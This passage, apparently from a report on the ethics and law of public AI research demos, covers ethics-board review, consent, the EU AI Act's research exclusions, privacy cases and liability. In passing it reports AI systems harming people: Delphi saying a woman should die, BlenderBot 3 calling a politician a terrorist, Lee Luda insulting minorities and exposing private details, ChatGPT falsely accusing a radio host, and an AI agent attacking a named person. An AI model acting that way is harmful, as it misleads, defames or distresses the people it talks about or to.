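This is an estimate of scale. GeekWire did not explain its percentage, which dates from the demo's early weeks and may not hold for the improved model that came later.

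The result also depends heavily on what counts as an error. In the laboratory, Jiang and colleagues had Delphi sort actions into good, bad and "discretionary", meaning a matter of personal choice. It chose the right category 80.4% of the time, or 93.5% when they merged good with discretionary. They merged the two because of cases like eating apples, which people may call good and Delphi calls discretionary. Applied to four million queries, the stricter measure gives about 784,000 errors, and the looser one, which doesn't count answers like the one about apples, gives about 260,000.

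Even a real disagreement isn't necessarily a moral mistake. In the journal version of the Delphi paper, the team describes the people who supplied its training judgements as mostly educated, white Americans, and doesn't endorse their views as correct. Whether Delphi agrees with these people therefore doesn't settle whether it is right. Tests of other language models often have the same problem. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers on the ethical competence of language models and found that existing tests focus mainly on whether a model matches human judgements.

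Most importantly, the count of 800,000 disputed answers doesn't measure how much harm was done. One of Delphi's verdicts, quoted by Carnegie Council, was that spending $15 million on Christmas presents for your own children is okay, but very few people have enough money to be misled by this. Another verdict was that a woman should die, and each of the two counts as one bad answer. Many visitors were also trying to get a bad answer and had no intention of following it.

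An estimate of harm therefore needs two more quantities. Reliance is the share of bad answers that someone acts on, and severity is how bad the consequences are when they do. Multiplying all four gives a rough measure of expected harm from bad advice:

queries × error rate × reliance × severity

Some invented numbers show how much reliance matters. If visitors act on one in 10,000 of Delphi's 800,000 disputed answers, they make 80 bad decisions. Now suppose a medical product answers 10,000 questions and is wrong 2% of the time, but patients act on half of its wrong answers. They make 100 bad decisions, even though the product receives a four-hundredth as many queries as Delphi and has a tenth of its error rate. The medical decisions are also likely to have more severe consequences, since they concern people's health.

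Nobody knows how much visitors relied on Delphi, and an average could hide a few who took it very seriously. The formula also leaves out harm that doesn't depend on anyone following advice, such as the distress of reading a racist answer or the damage to a bystander's reputation. A team would have to estimate those harms separately.

The developer's purpose can reduce the expected harm only by changing one of the four quantities, for example if visitors who know they are using a prototype act on fewer of its answers. But people can wrong a visitor without harming them. Researchers who publish someone's conversation without asking treat that person badly even if nobody reads it. A research purpose matters most for wrongs of this kind, because researchers who study their visitors owe them an explanation and a choice, however small the expected harm.

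## Do ethics boards review public demos?

At American universities, an institutional review board (IRB) checks whether researchers have explained a study to people and let them choose whether to take part. The board has at least five members, including one whose main concerns lie outside science and one with no other connection to the university. It can approve a study, demand changes or turn it down, and it can withdraw approval if the study causes unexpected serious harm. Such a board could have asked the Delphi or Galactica team useful questions before launch. But many public demos don't need a board's approval, and whether a demo needs it depends more on what the team records than on what the model might tell people.

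### The Common Rule, step by step

The Common Rule is the policy US federal agencies apply to research on people that they conduct, fund or regulate. A team about to open a demo to the public can work through the rule's text, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Protection of Human Subjects* (2021), as four questions.

The team first has to decide whether it is doing research. The rule, like the Belmont Report, defines research as work that aims to contribute to generalizable knowledge, and it explicitly includes development, testing and evaluation. A team is therefore doing research if it opens a demo to learn how people use its model and plans to publish what it learns. A team that only wants to show a finished result probably isn't.

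Some developers argue that collecting data just to test a model isn't research, because they want a better model and not general knowledge. SACHRP, the committee that advises the US health secretary on protecting people in research, accepts this argument in *IRB Considerations on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Human Subjects Research* (2022) only if the developers will never apply the model beyond the original data. If they are building a tool for a wider community, SACHRP thinks they are doing research. That would include developers who train a chatbot on its conversations with visitors so that it can talk to later visitors.

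Next, the team has to determine whether it is obtaining data about living people. A person becomes a human subject if a researcher studies information obtained through intervention or interaction with them, or obtains or uses their identifiable private information. Under the rule, interaction includes communication between investigator and subject, so it is slightly unclear whether typing to the investigator's chatbot counts. But people often tell chatbots their names and personal problems, so a demo's logs are likely to contain identifiable private information anyway.

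SACHRP's advice weighs against arguing that the logs are about the model's mistakes, not the visitors. The committee considered a similar argument about photographs of faces and advised against it, because boards would have to decide case by case what each piece of information was about.

Even research with human subjects may be exempt from most of the rule. Two exemptions matter here:

- Harmless activities: adults agree in advance to do something brief and benign, such as playing an online game, and the researchers either record nothing that readily identifies them, collect nothing that could damage them if it got out, or have a board check the privacy arrangements.
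- Secondary research: researchers study information that is already public, or that they record without identifying anyone, and they don't contact the people or try to re-identify them.

The exemption for harmless activities applies only if the researcher has no reason to think people will find the activity offensive or embarrassing, which makes it a poor fit for some demos. Meta warned visitors in its terms for BlenderBot 3 that the bot might make offensive statements, and a team that issues such a warning would struggle to claim that it had no reason to expect offence. The exemption also does not cover children, so a page that anyone can open without an account is unlikely to qualify.

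The exemption for secondary research is much broader. Once a team has published its visitors' conversations, other researchers can usually download and study them without a board's approval, so the original consent page may be the only one the visitors ever see. SACHRP concluded that much AI research complies with the rules but may not protect people adequately.

The rule applies to research with federal money or under federal regulation, so a company or hobbyist spending their own money usually doesn't have to follow it. Universities can require more than the rule does. The University of Nevada, Reno's *DHHS Regulations*, updated in August 2026, allows its board to adapt the federal criteria for low-risk research without federal support. Marymount University's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* requires review of all research that uses AI, whether or not it has human subjects,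 although most projects may turn out to be exempt.

### The same demo with and without a log

Suppose a university group with a federal grant builds a chatbot that answers tenants' questions about eviction and opens it to the public for a month. The group stores the conversations so it can publish a paper on what tenants ask and how often the chatbot's answers mislead them.

This is research, and the logs will contain names, addresses and details of unpaid rent, so the tenants are human subjects. The exemption for harmless activities looks doubtful, because a tenant who follows bad advice could lose a home. The exemption for secondary research doesn't fit, because the group is collecting the conversations for this study. The rule applies because of the grant, so the group needs a board's approval before it opens the page.

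The board would want to know that the group had kept the risks low, would keep the logs confidential and would get visitors' informed consent. The consent page would have to begin with a short account of the main reasons for and against taking part. It would also have to explain the study's purpose and foreseeable risks, say that visitors could leave at any time, and name someone to contact. It couldn't ask visitors to waive their legal rights or release the university from liability for negligence, so the group couldn't simply paste in ordinary website terms.

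Boards can sometimes waive consent, and SACHRP expected most AI research that reached them to qualify for a waiver. But it was mainly thinking of research on existing records, where finding and asking everyone would be impracticable. A demo's visitors are already on the page, so the group running the demo can easily ask them.

If the group runs the same chatbot for the same month but stores nothing, it obtains no information about anyone. The demo then has no human subjects, so the Common Rule doesn't require a review, even though the tenants get the same answers and face the same risk of losing their homes.

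This result is odd, but it follows from a rule that protects people as sources of data. In a drug trial, the researchers who might injure a patient also record what happens to the patient, so a rule triggered by data collection covers the injury too. A demo can give people advice without recording anything about them, so the same rule can miss harm from bad advice. The rule also gives a team a small incentive not to keep the logs that would help it notice bad advice.

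### Why boards leave out harm to society

Even when a board reviews a demo, it has to leave some harms out of its assessment. Paragraph 46.111(a)(2) of the Common Rule requires a board to find the risks to subjects reasonable in relation to any benefits to them and to the importance of the knowledge the study may produce. It also directs boards not to consider "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research", such as effects on public policy.

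Such a limit is defensible. Without it, board members could block a study of policing or immigration because they disliked the policies its findings might support. Boards also have no special ability to predict how society will use a discovery.

But the limit excludes much of what people worry about in AI. A board reviewing Stanford's Alpaca project, for example, could have counted the scientific value of showing how cheaply a team can build a chatbot, but would probably have had to ignore what other people might do with that knowledge. SACHRP objected that the benefits and harms of AI research may both affect everyone, but boards can count only the benefits. It also expected most boards to interpret the limit as preventing them from considering harm to groups, such as reinforcing existing bias.

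The instruction about long-range effects doesn't obviously cover harm to bystanders, which can be an immediate effect of running a demo, as when BlenderBot 3 called a former politician a terrorist. The rule barely addresses people who aren't subjects. It requires boards to have procedures for reporting unanticipated problems that put subjects "or others" at risk, but its approval criteria don't require them to consider risks to others in advance.

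SACHRP's *The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm* (2022) recommends that boards consider risks to non-subjects anyway, and reports that many already do. Critics call this "mission creep", meaning that boards are taking on work nobody assigned them. The committee accepts that the worry is legitimate but says it doesn't justify ignoring the people at risk. It proposes that boards consider only risks greater than those of ordinary life, and that they could rely on other university bodies with more relevant expertise. This seems a reasonable compromise, but the list of SACHRP (2022) recommendations describes them as advisory. The compromise also wouldn't help the bystanders of a demo that stores nothing, because no board would review the demo.

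### What four demo teams reported

The teams behind four well-known demos have said more about consent than about ethics boards.

WildChat, a collection of conversations from two free chatbots that ran on OpenAI's models, had the most careful consent procedure. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) explain in *WildChat* that visitors first saw an agreement about the collection, use and sharing of their data. If they accepted, a second window asked them to confirm that the team could publish or share it. They could chat only after agreeing to both. This is better than mentioning publication only in the terms of use, because someone who clicks through the first screen without reading it still sees a one-sentence question about publication.

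Zhao and colleagues don't mention an ethics board, but they report that the legal team at the Allen Institute for AI reviewed every data release for compliance with data protection law and ethical standards. DARPA, the US military's research agency, partly funded the work, and the Common Rule names the Department of Defense as an example of an agency it covers. The project therefore had reason to ask whether it needed board review. A board may have found the work exempt, and the team may not have thought this worth reporting.

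A board might still have improved the project. Zhao and colleagues removed names and phone numbers, and replaced each visitor's internet address with a scrambled code. They argue this makes it infeasible to trace a conversation back to a person, but acknowledge that researchers could use the codes and browser details to link one user's conversations together. Ten linked conversations can reveal much more about someone than any one of them, and an outsider on a board might have asked whether the automatic removal of names was enough.

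Xu, Ju and colleagues write in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* that the published BlenderBot 3 conversations came from people who chose to share them, and that identifying details were removed. But sharing was the default in the demo, so some of them probably never noticed the box they could untick. Strangers also read some of the conversations, because Meta paid crowdworkers to judge their quality. Xu and colleagues don't mention an ethics board on their project page, and a company using its own money wouldn't normally need one.

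*LMSYS-Chat-1M* (2023), a dataset from the team behind Chatbot Arena, stresses that visitors to the team's website knew they were chatting with language models. The people on 4chan and r/ChangeMyView did not. But knowing that you are talking to a machine isn't the same as agreeing to take part in research, so the team reserved the right in its terms of use to collect conversations for research.

The Delphi team added its three tick-boxes only after the launch, so people who asked questions in the first days didn't see them. The Allen Institute decided to revise its own review of public-facing programs, which was probably the right place to start, because most of the harm people feared from Delphi came from its answers, and a board concerned with visitors' data might not have considered them.

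### Reviews outside the ethics board

Stanford University set up its Ethics and Society Review to cover some of what ethics boards leave out. It makes ethical reflection a condition of research funding, so a researcher who skips the review doesn't get the grant. The review also happens early, when the team can still change its plans easily. SACHRP lists it among the tools that might help institutions deal with the potential harms of AI research.

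Review at the funding stage is less helpful for demos. A team may decide to open a demo only once the model works, which can be a year or more after the grant application. A project as cheap as Alpaca, which came from the same university, may never need its own grant application. The review would work better for demos if researchers had to return to it before putting anything online.

#### Training researchers at Oxford

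A doctoral programme in health data science at the University of Oxford puts more of the responsibility on the researchers. *Training Ethically Responsible AI Researchers* (Yuan, Vanea and colleagues, 2020) describes how the programme's students assess the ethical impact of four projects in their first year. Halfway through the second year, they present an assessment of their doctoral research to their supervisors and classmates. Students must consider harms to society as well as to participants, and how to reduce them.

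An Oxford student is therefore supposed to think about the kind of long-range effect that an American board is told to ignore. An American board can refuse a project, but Yuan and colleagues describe no power for the Oxford supervisors or the class to stop one. Two of the paper's four writers were students on the programme and the other two helped to run its ethics teaching, so their account is sympathetic. They admit that nobody knows yet whether the training produces more responsible researchers.

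These approaches would work well together, especially where a committee can only advise and much depends on the researchers' judgement, as in the Zurich experiment on Reddit.

#### Conferences

AI researchers publish mainly through conferences, and several of these have added ethics requirements. NeurIPS, one of the largest, asked authors in 2020 to write statements about the broader impact of their work. Shevlane studied these reforms in his doctoral thesis, *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, which is based on 42 interviews with members of the AI research community. He found some minor successes in changing how researchers share their work, but slow progress overall.

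The main difficulty is timing. By the time a conference receives a paper, the team has trained the model, and authors often post the paper online during review. They are also expected to publish their code. Shevlane writes that AI systems spread with a kind of "diplomatic immunity" because people at first treat them as scientific knowledge rather than as potentially hazardous machines. Rejecting a paper may punish its authors, but it doesn't remove the model from the computers of thousands of people who have downloaded it.

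A conference may cause a team to launch a demo earlier than it otherwise would. A team that submits a live demo to the Association for Computational Linguistics, instead of an installable package, has to put its system online before any reviewer has seen it. The organisers could avoid this quite easily by accepting a password-protected link and asking authors to keep the password in place until the ethics review is complete.

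Shevlane also discusses authors' incentive to avoid controversial topics in their impact statements. They want their papers accepted, so they have little reason to describe the worst thing a stranger might do with the model. An ethics reviewer who reads only the statement may therefore learn less than someone who spends ten minutes trying to break the demo.

#### Companies

A company can review its own demos quickly, with people who understand the system and have the authority to delay a launch. It can also consider any kind of harm, including harm to society. But Yuan and colleagues warn that a company's ethics committee may have a conflict of interest because its members work for the organisation that wants to release the system. An American ethics board must include someone from outside the institution and can't let members vote on projects in which they have a conflicting interest, but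 a company's own committee doesn't have to follow either rule.

The legal review of WildChat had another limit, even though it took place at a non-profit institute. It could check whether releasing the data was lawful, but by then people had already used the chatbot. A review before launch would have to cover the chatbot's answers as well as the data. The ethics review that the Partnership on AI asks for before a research release comes closer to this, but its guidance is voluntary. Companies also rarely publish their reviewers' decisions, so outsiders can't easily tell whether a review was serious or just a formality.

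### Do boards know enough about AI?

Many researchers would be alarmed if every demo had to go to an ethics board. One common objection is that boards don't understand the technology, and Yuan and colleagues say that boards often lack the necessary technical expertise. Another is that boards are slow, and even a short wait seems long when a researcher can put a model online in ten minutes. Eto, Miller and Lifson (2026), writing about health care, find that boards struggle to keep pace with AI, which leads to delays and to gaps in their assessment of risk.

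Boards can partly fix their lack of expertise. The Common Rule lets them invite outside specialists to advise them, though not to vote. The University of Washington does this under guidance that took effect in August 2025. Its researchers fill in an extra form about the AI system, and the board reviews one stage of development at a time. In the first two stages, the system must not affect anyone's treatment. It may affect patients in the third stage, which it can enter only after the researchers have tested and validated it. The university generally consults AI specialists about the second and third stages. It has also widened its interpretation of "human subject" to cover some studies of supposedly anonymous data, because AI can make it easier to identify the people in it.

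A typical public demo reverses this order, since the public gets the prototype first and the researchers use the reactions to find out whether it works. But the guidance applies only to research that the medical school leads and that recruits the university's patients or uses its medical data, so it wouldn't cover a general chatbot from the university's computer scientists.

Most other recent guidance also covers AI as a tool for conducting studies. The University of Michigan's *AI Use in Human Research Studies* covers AI that collects or analyses data or influences how a study treats its participants, while Rutgers' *AI in Human Subjects Research* (2026) helps researchers explain AI in consent forms. In Europe, a forum of member states and research organisations issued a third version of its guidelines on generative AI in research in May 2026, though *Aligning U.S. IRBs with Emerging EU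 AI Research Standards* (2026) notes that they aren't binding. These documents offer little help in deciding whether a team needs approval to put a chatbot on a web page.

It's also doubtful that demo teams have lacked technical expertise. Microsoft, Meta and the Allen Institute had plenty and still misjudged what the public would do with Tay, Galactica and Delphi. A non-scientist on a board may be just as likely as an engineer to ask what happens when someone types in a slur or a question about suicide.

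Delay is a more serious problem, because many demos are harmless and a full board meeting for each would waste time. Eto and colleagues propose matching the depth of review to a project's maturity and its potential effect on people. Northeastern University's *New Form* (2025) has the more modest aim of giving the board the right information about AI at the start so that it can review studies more efficiently. The Common Rule also has an expedited procedure for low-risk research, in which one experienced reviewer can approve a study, but only the full board can reject it. Universities could use the same procedure for demos, including those that store nothing. A music generator might then need only a short form and one reviewer, while the eviction chatbot would go to the full board.

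## How does the law treat a research demo?

A demo can break the law even if an ethics board has approved it. A team that lets people in Europe use its demo may have to comply with the EU's AI Act and with data protection law, and anyone the demo harms may be able to sue. None of these laws has a separate category for public demos. A research purpose can exempt a system entirely from the AI Act, but it helps much less under data protection law and is rarely a defence if someone sues over harm.

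### The AI Act's research exclusions

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts most of its duties on "providers", the people or organisations that develop an AI system and place it on the EU market or put it into service under their own name. Universities and developers outside Europe can be providers. Wernick and Meding (2025) point out in *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* that a model joined to a user interface counts as an AI system, so a demo on a website can be one.

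Whether the Act applies to a demo depends largely on three terms:

- Making available means supplying a system for distribution or use on the EU market in the course of a commercial activity, whether for payment or free of charge.
- Placing on the market means making a system available there for the first time.
- Putting into service means supplying a system for its intended purpose, either to the first organisation or professional who will use it or for the developer's own use.

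Under the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), a developer can place a system on the market by offering access through a web page. Being free or keeping its weights private therefore doesn't exempt a demo from the AI Act, but being non-commercial might. Under the EU's general guide to its product rules, which Wernick and Meding summarise, whether an activity is commercial is decided case by case, based on how regularly someone supplies the product, who they are and what they intend. A non-profit's activity can be commercial, but occasional supply by a charity or hobbyist usually isn't. Wernick and Meding think the AI Act's idea of commercial activity is broad enough to include professional research. They acknowledge the opposing view that academic science isn't commerce, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

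The Act also has two exclusions for research. Article 2(6) excludes systems developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development", and can apply for as long as that remains their only purpose. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development only until a system reaches the market or goes into service. Testing in real-world conditions doesn't qualify, according to the text of Article 2(8) reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*.

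Wernick and Meding noticed that the science exclusion mentions putting a system into service but not placing it on the market. They concluded that publishing a system might fall outside the exclusion even if the purpose is scientific. The European Commission has since taken a more generous view. Its *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) give the example of researchers studying whether people can tell a talking AI system from a human. They may place the system on the market or put it into service without telling people what it is, but they lose the exclusion if they also put it into service for another purpose. The guidelines aren't binding, but they are good evidence of how regulators will interpret the Act.

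### Three demos under the Act

Suppose a university group puts a chatbot on a public web page to study how people question it. The group stores the conversations, plans to close the page after a month and explains this to visitors. The group has a good claim to the science exclusion, at least on the Commission's interpretation.

Visitors will also use the chatbot for their own ends, such as homework, but the Act defines a system's intended purpose by what the provider writes in its instructions, promotional material and technical documentation. A website that advertises practical uses, as Galactica's did, would therefore be poor evidence of a purely scientific purpose.

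The group's position is weaker if it only wants to demonstrate a finished model. Wernick and Meding doubt that publishing a result is part of research, if research means systematic investigation. The group would then have to argue that a free university demo isn't a commercial activity. That argument is fairly convincing for a page that stays up for two weeks, but less so for one that runs for years.

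A company laboratory with the same page would find both arguments harder to make. Meta, for example, ran BlenderBot 3 partly to bring its chatbots closer to product quality. The Act exempts this kind of product-oriented research only until the system reaches the market or goes into service, according to an introductory recital reproduced in AI Act Explorer, an online edition of the Act. Companies can still qualify for the science exclusion in some cases. Wernick and Meding cite commentators who think some work at units such as Google Health could count as scientific research.

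A team might invite 50 volunteers to a closed trial of the chatbot before launch. If the volunteers work through invented problems in a laboratory, the pre-launch exclusion applies. If they use the chatbot at home for their own problems, the trial looks like testing in real-world conditions, and the team would need the science exclusion instead. Without this limit on the pre-launch exclusion, a company could release a system to thousands of people and call the release a test, though it seems odd that a cautious trial can lose the exclusion by being realistic.

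### Testing in real-world conditions

Articles 60 and 61 give providers a lawful way to run realistic trials of high-risk systems before launch. These are systems that could seriously affect people's safety or rights, such as those that rank job applicants or mark pupils' work.

The provider must submit a testing plan to a national authority, obtain its approval and register the trial. The trial can last six months and be extended once, by up to six more. Qualified people must oversee it, and the provider must be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. Each participant must give informed consent beforehand, after a clear explanation of the trial's aims, length and conditions. Participants can leave at any time without giving a reason and ask the provider to delete their data. These rules are close to what an ethics board would require.

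If a provider meets all these conditions, running the trial does not count as placing the system on the market. The procedure would suit a university that wants to try an essay-marking system in three schools, but it would be hard to use for an open web page because the provider has to document every participant's consent. Most chatbot demos aren't high-risk, so their developers don't need the procedure. The Act usually mainly requires these developers to tell people they are dealing with AI.

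### What applies in December 2026

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, left both research exclusions unchanged. It extended Article 60 to high-risk AI in more kinds of regulated product, including medical devices, and allowed member states to set up similar trials in sectors such as aviation. It also postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems.

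| Date | What applies from then |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The Act's scope, including the research exclusions, and the first prohibited practices |
| 2 August 2026 | The duty to tell people they are dealing with AI, and Articles 60 and 61 |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | Requirements for high-risk systems in listed uses, such as hiring and education |
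| 2 August 2028 | Requirements for high-risk AI in regulated products |

The new bans cover systems built to produce such images and systems that will foreseeably produce them because the provider has no reasonable safeguards. A researcher who puts an image model online with no filter could therefore break the law without intending any harm. Providers who control a web interface may also need a way to monitor and report misuse.

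#### Telling visitors that it is AI

Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires providers to make sure that people know they are interacting with an AI system, unless this is obvious. The European Commission interprets this exception narrowly. A provider can't rely on it if the general public, including children and elderly people, can use the system and might be less likely to realise that it is AI. A public demo may therefore need to tell users this even if it is on a page about a new language model.

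One prominent notice before the first exchange is usually enough to meet the duty, though the Commission expects reminders where people might be misled or distressed, such as in conversations about health or money. A notice only in the terms and conditions doesn't count, and neither does a technical remark that the system "uses LLMs". Agents should also disclose the person they act for, which would have told Scott Shambaugh whose agent had attacked him.

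Providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video must also mark the output so that software can recognise it as AI-generated, much as the Alpaca team did with its watermark. Providers of systems already on the market before August 2026 had until 2 December to comply. Publishing a system under an open-source licence doesn't remove either duty.

### Does the research exclusion invite evasion?

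Some legal scholars worry that companies will use the science exclusion to avoid the Act. Aalborg University's *The AI Act’s Research Exemption* (2023) announces a talk by Liane Colonna, a law professor at Stockholm University, on whether the exemption in the draft Act enabled "regulatory arbitrage", which means using gaps between rules to escape the stricter ones. Colonna criticised the draft for overlooking how often public and private organisations work together in modern research. In such a partnership, a company could label a system as research while a university runs it, then use what it learns in a product.

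*Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) classifies the ways firms might sidestep the AI Act without clearly breaking it, starting with the Act's scope. It calls this "avoision", meaning conduct between lawful avoidance and unlawful evasion. A good example would be a company that calls a public demo research while training its next product on the conversations.

Wernick and Meding worry, by contrast, that the exclusions protect researchers too little. Machine-learning conferences encourage researchers to publish their code and models, but doing so might make an academic a provider with the same duties as Google. For a high-risk system, those duties include risk management, detailed documentation and upkeep after publication, which few research groups could afford. Fines for breaking the high-risk rules can reach €15 million.

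They want the EU to confirm researchers' freedom to publish, perhaps with a label showing that a system doesn't yet comply with the Act, and with safeguards to stop companies from using the same route to release products. Until then, they advise researchers to publish a model without an interface where possible and to restrict it to scientific use. This might reduce a team's legal risk, but the team would have no public demo and would lose control over how people use the model.

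Both sides are partly right because the answer depends largely on the words "sole purpose". *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny* gives some clear cases: a system that researchers develop and use only in a laboratory is exempt, while a commercial tool stays under the Act even if someone uses it only for research. But it is unclear what happens when researchers take over a system meant for practical use, and EU law has no single definition of scientific research.

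This dispute matters less for most demos than either side suggests. A chatbot team that qualifies for the science exclusion mainly avoids the small burdens of displaying a notice and marking its output. The exclusion matters much more for high-risk systems, especially once their requirements start to apply in December 2027. It would be reasonable to interpret it generously for a university study with a research question and an end date, and strictly for a company that keeps its page open indefinitely and trains its products on the conversations.

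### Personal data

The science exclusion doesn't affect the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. The GDPR makes some allowances for research, such as letting researchers reuse data collected for another purpose, but they still need a legal basis and proper safeguards. A separate proposal to amend the GDPR was still going through the EU's legislative process in July 2026, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026).

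#### Italy and ChatGPT

On 30 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. ChatGPT's free version was still labeled a "research preview" at the time. The authority objected that OpenAI hadn't properly informed the people whose data it collected and seemed to have no legal basis for training its models on so much personal information. It also objected that ChatGPT gave false information about people and didn't check users' ages, although OpenAI's terms set a minimum age of 13.

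OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy and restored it about four weeks later. By then it had published more information about how it used data, given people a way to object to training on their data, and added an age check for Italian users. In December 2024 Italy's data protection authority announced a €15 million fine and ordered OpenAI to run a six-month public information campaign. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate and appealed. A court in Rome suspended the fine in March 2025 while it considered the case.

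The fine is therefore weak evidence of what the law requires, but the 2023 order shows that a regulator can take a popular preview offline in one country within days. A small team could easily meet some of the authority's objections with a clear notice and an age check. The objection about training data is harder to meet, because a team that builds its demo on someone else's model often doesn't know what personal information the model was trained on.

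#### South Korea and Lee Luda

In December 2020, the South Korean company Scatter Lab launched Lee Luda, a chatbot with the persona of a 20-year-old student, on Facebook Messenger. Hundreds of thousands of people used it within weeks. Scatter Lab withdrew it in January 2021, after it insulted minorities and users noticed what looked like real people's private details in its replies.

The private details came from Scatter Lab's earlier apps, including one that analysed couples' messages and gave relationship advice. South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission found that the company had trained Lee Luda on about 9.4 billion messages from some 600,000 people without removing names, phone numbers or addresses. The chatbot chose its replies from about 100 million sentences written by women in their twenties. The apps' privacy policies mentioned developing new services, but the commission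 decided in April 2021 that users hadn't consented to this use by logging in. It imposed penalties of 103.3 million won, about $93,000 at the time.

The research claim mattered most for a smaller set of data, 1,431 sentences from the conversations that Scatter Lab had published alongside an AI model on the code-sharing site GitHub. Korean law allows organisations to use data for scientific research without consent if it is pseudonymised, meaning that it doesn't identify anyone without additional information. But the sentences still contained first names, place names and details of people's relationships. The commission found that Scatter Lab had broken the law by publishing information that could help identify someone.

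The commission's decision allowed for genuine research on properly pseudonymised data, but it didn't accept that a research purpose could make up for failing to protect the people in the data. The same reasoning would apply to a demo team that publishes its visitors' conversations after a careless attempt to remove names.

### Who pays when a demo causes harm?

The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products even if they weren't careless. It treats software as a product, including AI that runs on the developer's own server. National laws must apply it to products that reach the market or go into service after 9 December 2026, and demos launched before then stay under older rules.

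An injured person has to show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but a court can presume either if the technology makes proof too difficult. Compensation covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of personal files. It doesn't cover purely financial losses, breaches of privacy or discrimination. A tenant who loses money because of a chatbot's bad advice would probably have no claim under the directive, but a person might have one if they suffered a recognised psychological illness after a chatbot told them they should die.

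The directive does not cover free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, which should protect many academic projects. But supplying software in exchange for personal data can count as commercial, unless the developer uses the data only to improve the software's security, compatibility or interoperability. A group that collects identifiable conversations to train a better chatbot could therefore lose the exemption even if it charges nothing.

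A warning alone can't make a defective product safe, because the test is how much safety the public is entitled to expect. A prototype label might lower that expectation, but it is unlikely to excuse a chatbot that encourages suicide. Manufacturers can usually avoid liability for a defect that nobody could have discovered with the scientific knowledge of the time. This defence would rarely help a team whose launch announcement describes the fault. Keeping quiet about the fault wouldn't help either, because the defence depends on whether anyone could have discovered it.

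The European Commission also proposed a directive to make negligence claims over AI easier, but withdrew it in 2025. Claims outside the product rules therefore still depend mostly on national law.

#### Walters v. OpenAI

The directive doesn't cover damage to someone's reputation, but an American court considered such a case in 2025. Goldman's *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* describes how a journalist, Frederick Riehl, asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving a gun-rights foundation. ChatGPT falsely replied that the lawsuit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling the foundation's money. Riehl knew that ChatGPT made things up and worked out within 90 minutes that the claim was false. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation.

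In May 2025 Judge Tracie Cason of the Superior Court of Gwinnett County, Georgia, decided the case for OpenAI without a trial. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, LLC* (2025) explains that a statement is defamatory in Georgia only if people could reasonably understand it as describing actual facts. Cason held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have understood the summary that way. An important reason was that ChatGPT had "repeatedly warned" Riehl about inaccurate information, according to MLex's *US judge hands win to OpenAI, finding Georgia radio host wasn't defamed* (2025). She also found that Walters had not shown that OpenAI acted with negligence or actual malice, and that he had no damages to recover.

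Walters' lawyer had argued that a prudent person wouldn't release a system that invents false statements about people, which is close to the general case against careless demos. According to the ABA Journal, Cason replied that a publisher isn't negligent simply because it knows it can make mistakes. She relied partly on expert evidence that OpenAI led the industry in reducing errors and had done a great deal to warn users. A small team that put a model online without checks would find it harder to show that it had been careful.

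A disclaimer won't necessarily defeat other defamation claims. The decision came from one state trial court, so other courts don't have to follow it. It also concerned an unusually well-informed reader, Riehl, who had seen the warnings and soon stopped believing the answer. A visitor to a demo might believe a false accusation, or post a screenshot of it without the warning to people who, unlike Riehl, may never have seen one.

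## What do researchers learn from the public's use?

A team that puts a prototype online accepts the risk of complaints and lawsuits partly because it hopes to learn from visitors. The Delphi and BlenderBot 3 teams both published what they did with the public's data, and both ended up with a better model. Other researchers have since studied millions of conversations from free public chatbots. Their work supports the claim that researchers learn from demos, but it is weaker evidence that the researchers needed so many visitors. It also gives good reason to distrust failure rates based on visitors' own complaints.

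### From Delphi's visitors to a retrained model

Jiang and colleagues selected 78,131 of the public's roughly four million questions, about 2%, to train Delphi+, the improved version of Delphi. They used keywords to find questions about particular kinds of people. About 13,000 concerned gender, 16,000 race and 30,000 other identities, such as religion or nationality. Jiang and colleagues describe the selected questions in the 2022 paper as ones that visitors asked often, but in the journal version as ones that Delphi had got wrong, so it is unclear how far the team picked out known failures.

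At least three annotators saw each question with Delphi's answer and corrected the answer if they thought it was wrong. When the annotators disagreed, the team kept the different answers. This produced about 200,000 examples, which the team added to the original 1.7 million.

To see whether the new model, Delphi+, was less biased, the team repeated its human-rights test of 8,094 plain statements. Delphi had failed to agree with 1.30% of them (about 105), and Delphi+ failed to agree with 0.68% (about 55). Delphi+ was as accurate as Delphi on the ordinary test questions. When the team reworded the statements to say that people "should have" each right, Delphi already failed on only about 15, and Delphi+ failed on about 11.

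The improvement was uneven. The failure rate on statements about people's social and economic status fell from 6.07% to 2.02%, but the rate for religion rose from 0.22% to 0.44%, which is probably only one or two more wrong answers. Delphi already had no errors about gender on this test, so the 13,000 questions about gender could not improve that result.

The visitors' questions clearly helped, but the team didn't compare them with the same number of questions written by paid workers. The team could also have used the human-rights test, which needs no visitors, to find the model's weak spots and then paid for more examples covering them. The public's special contribution was probably the questions nobody would have thought to commission, such as whether genocide is acceptable for the greater good. Jiang and colleagues say the original training data contained too few such trade-offs.

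### From BlenderBot 3's conversations to its successor

Xu and colleagues released more than 353,000 conversations (about 6.2 million messages) and 155,000 pieces of feedback from the BlenderBot 3 demo. They used part of this data to train a successor, BlenderBot 3x. Paid raters judged 94.4% of BlenderBot 3x's responses good, compared with 85.3% of BlenderBot 3's.

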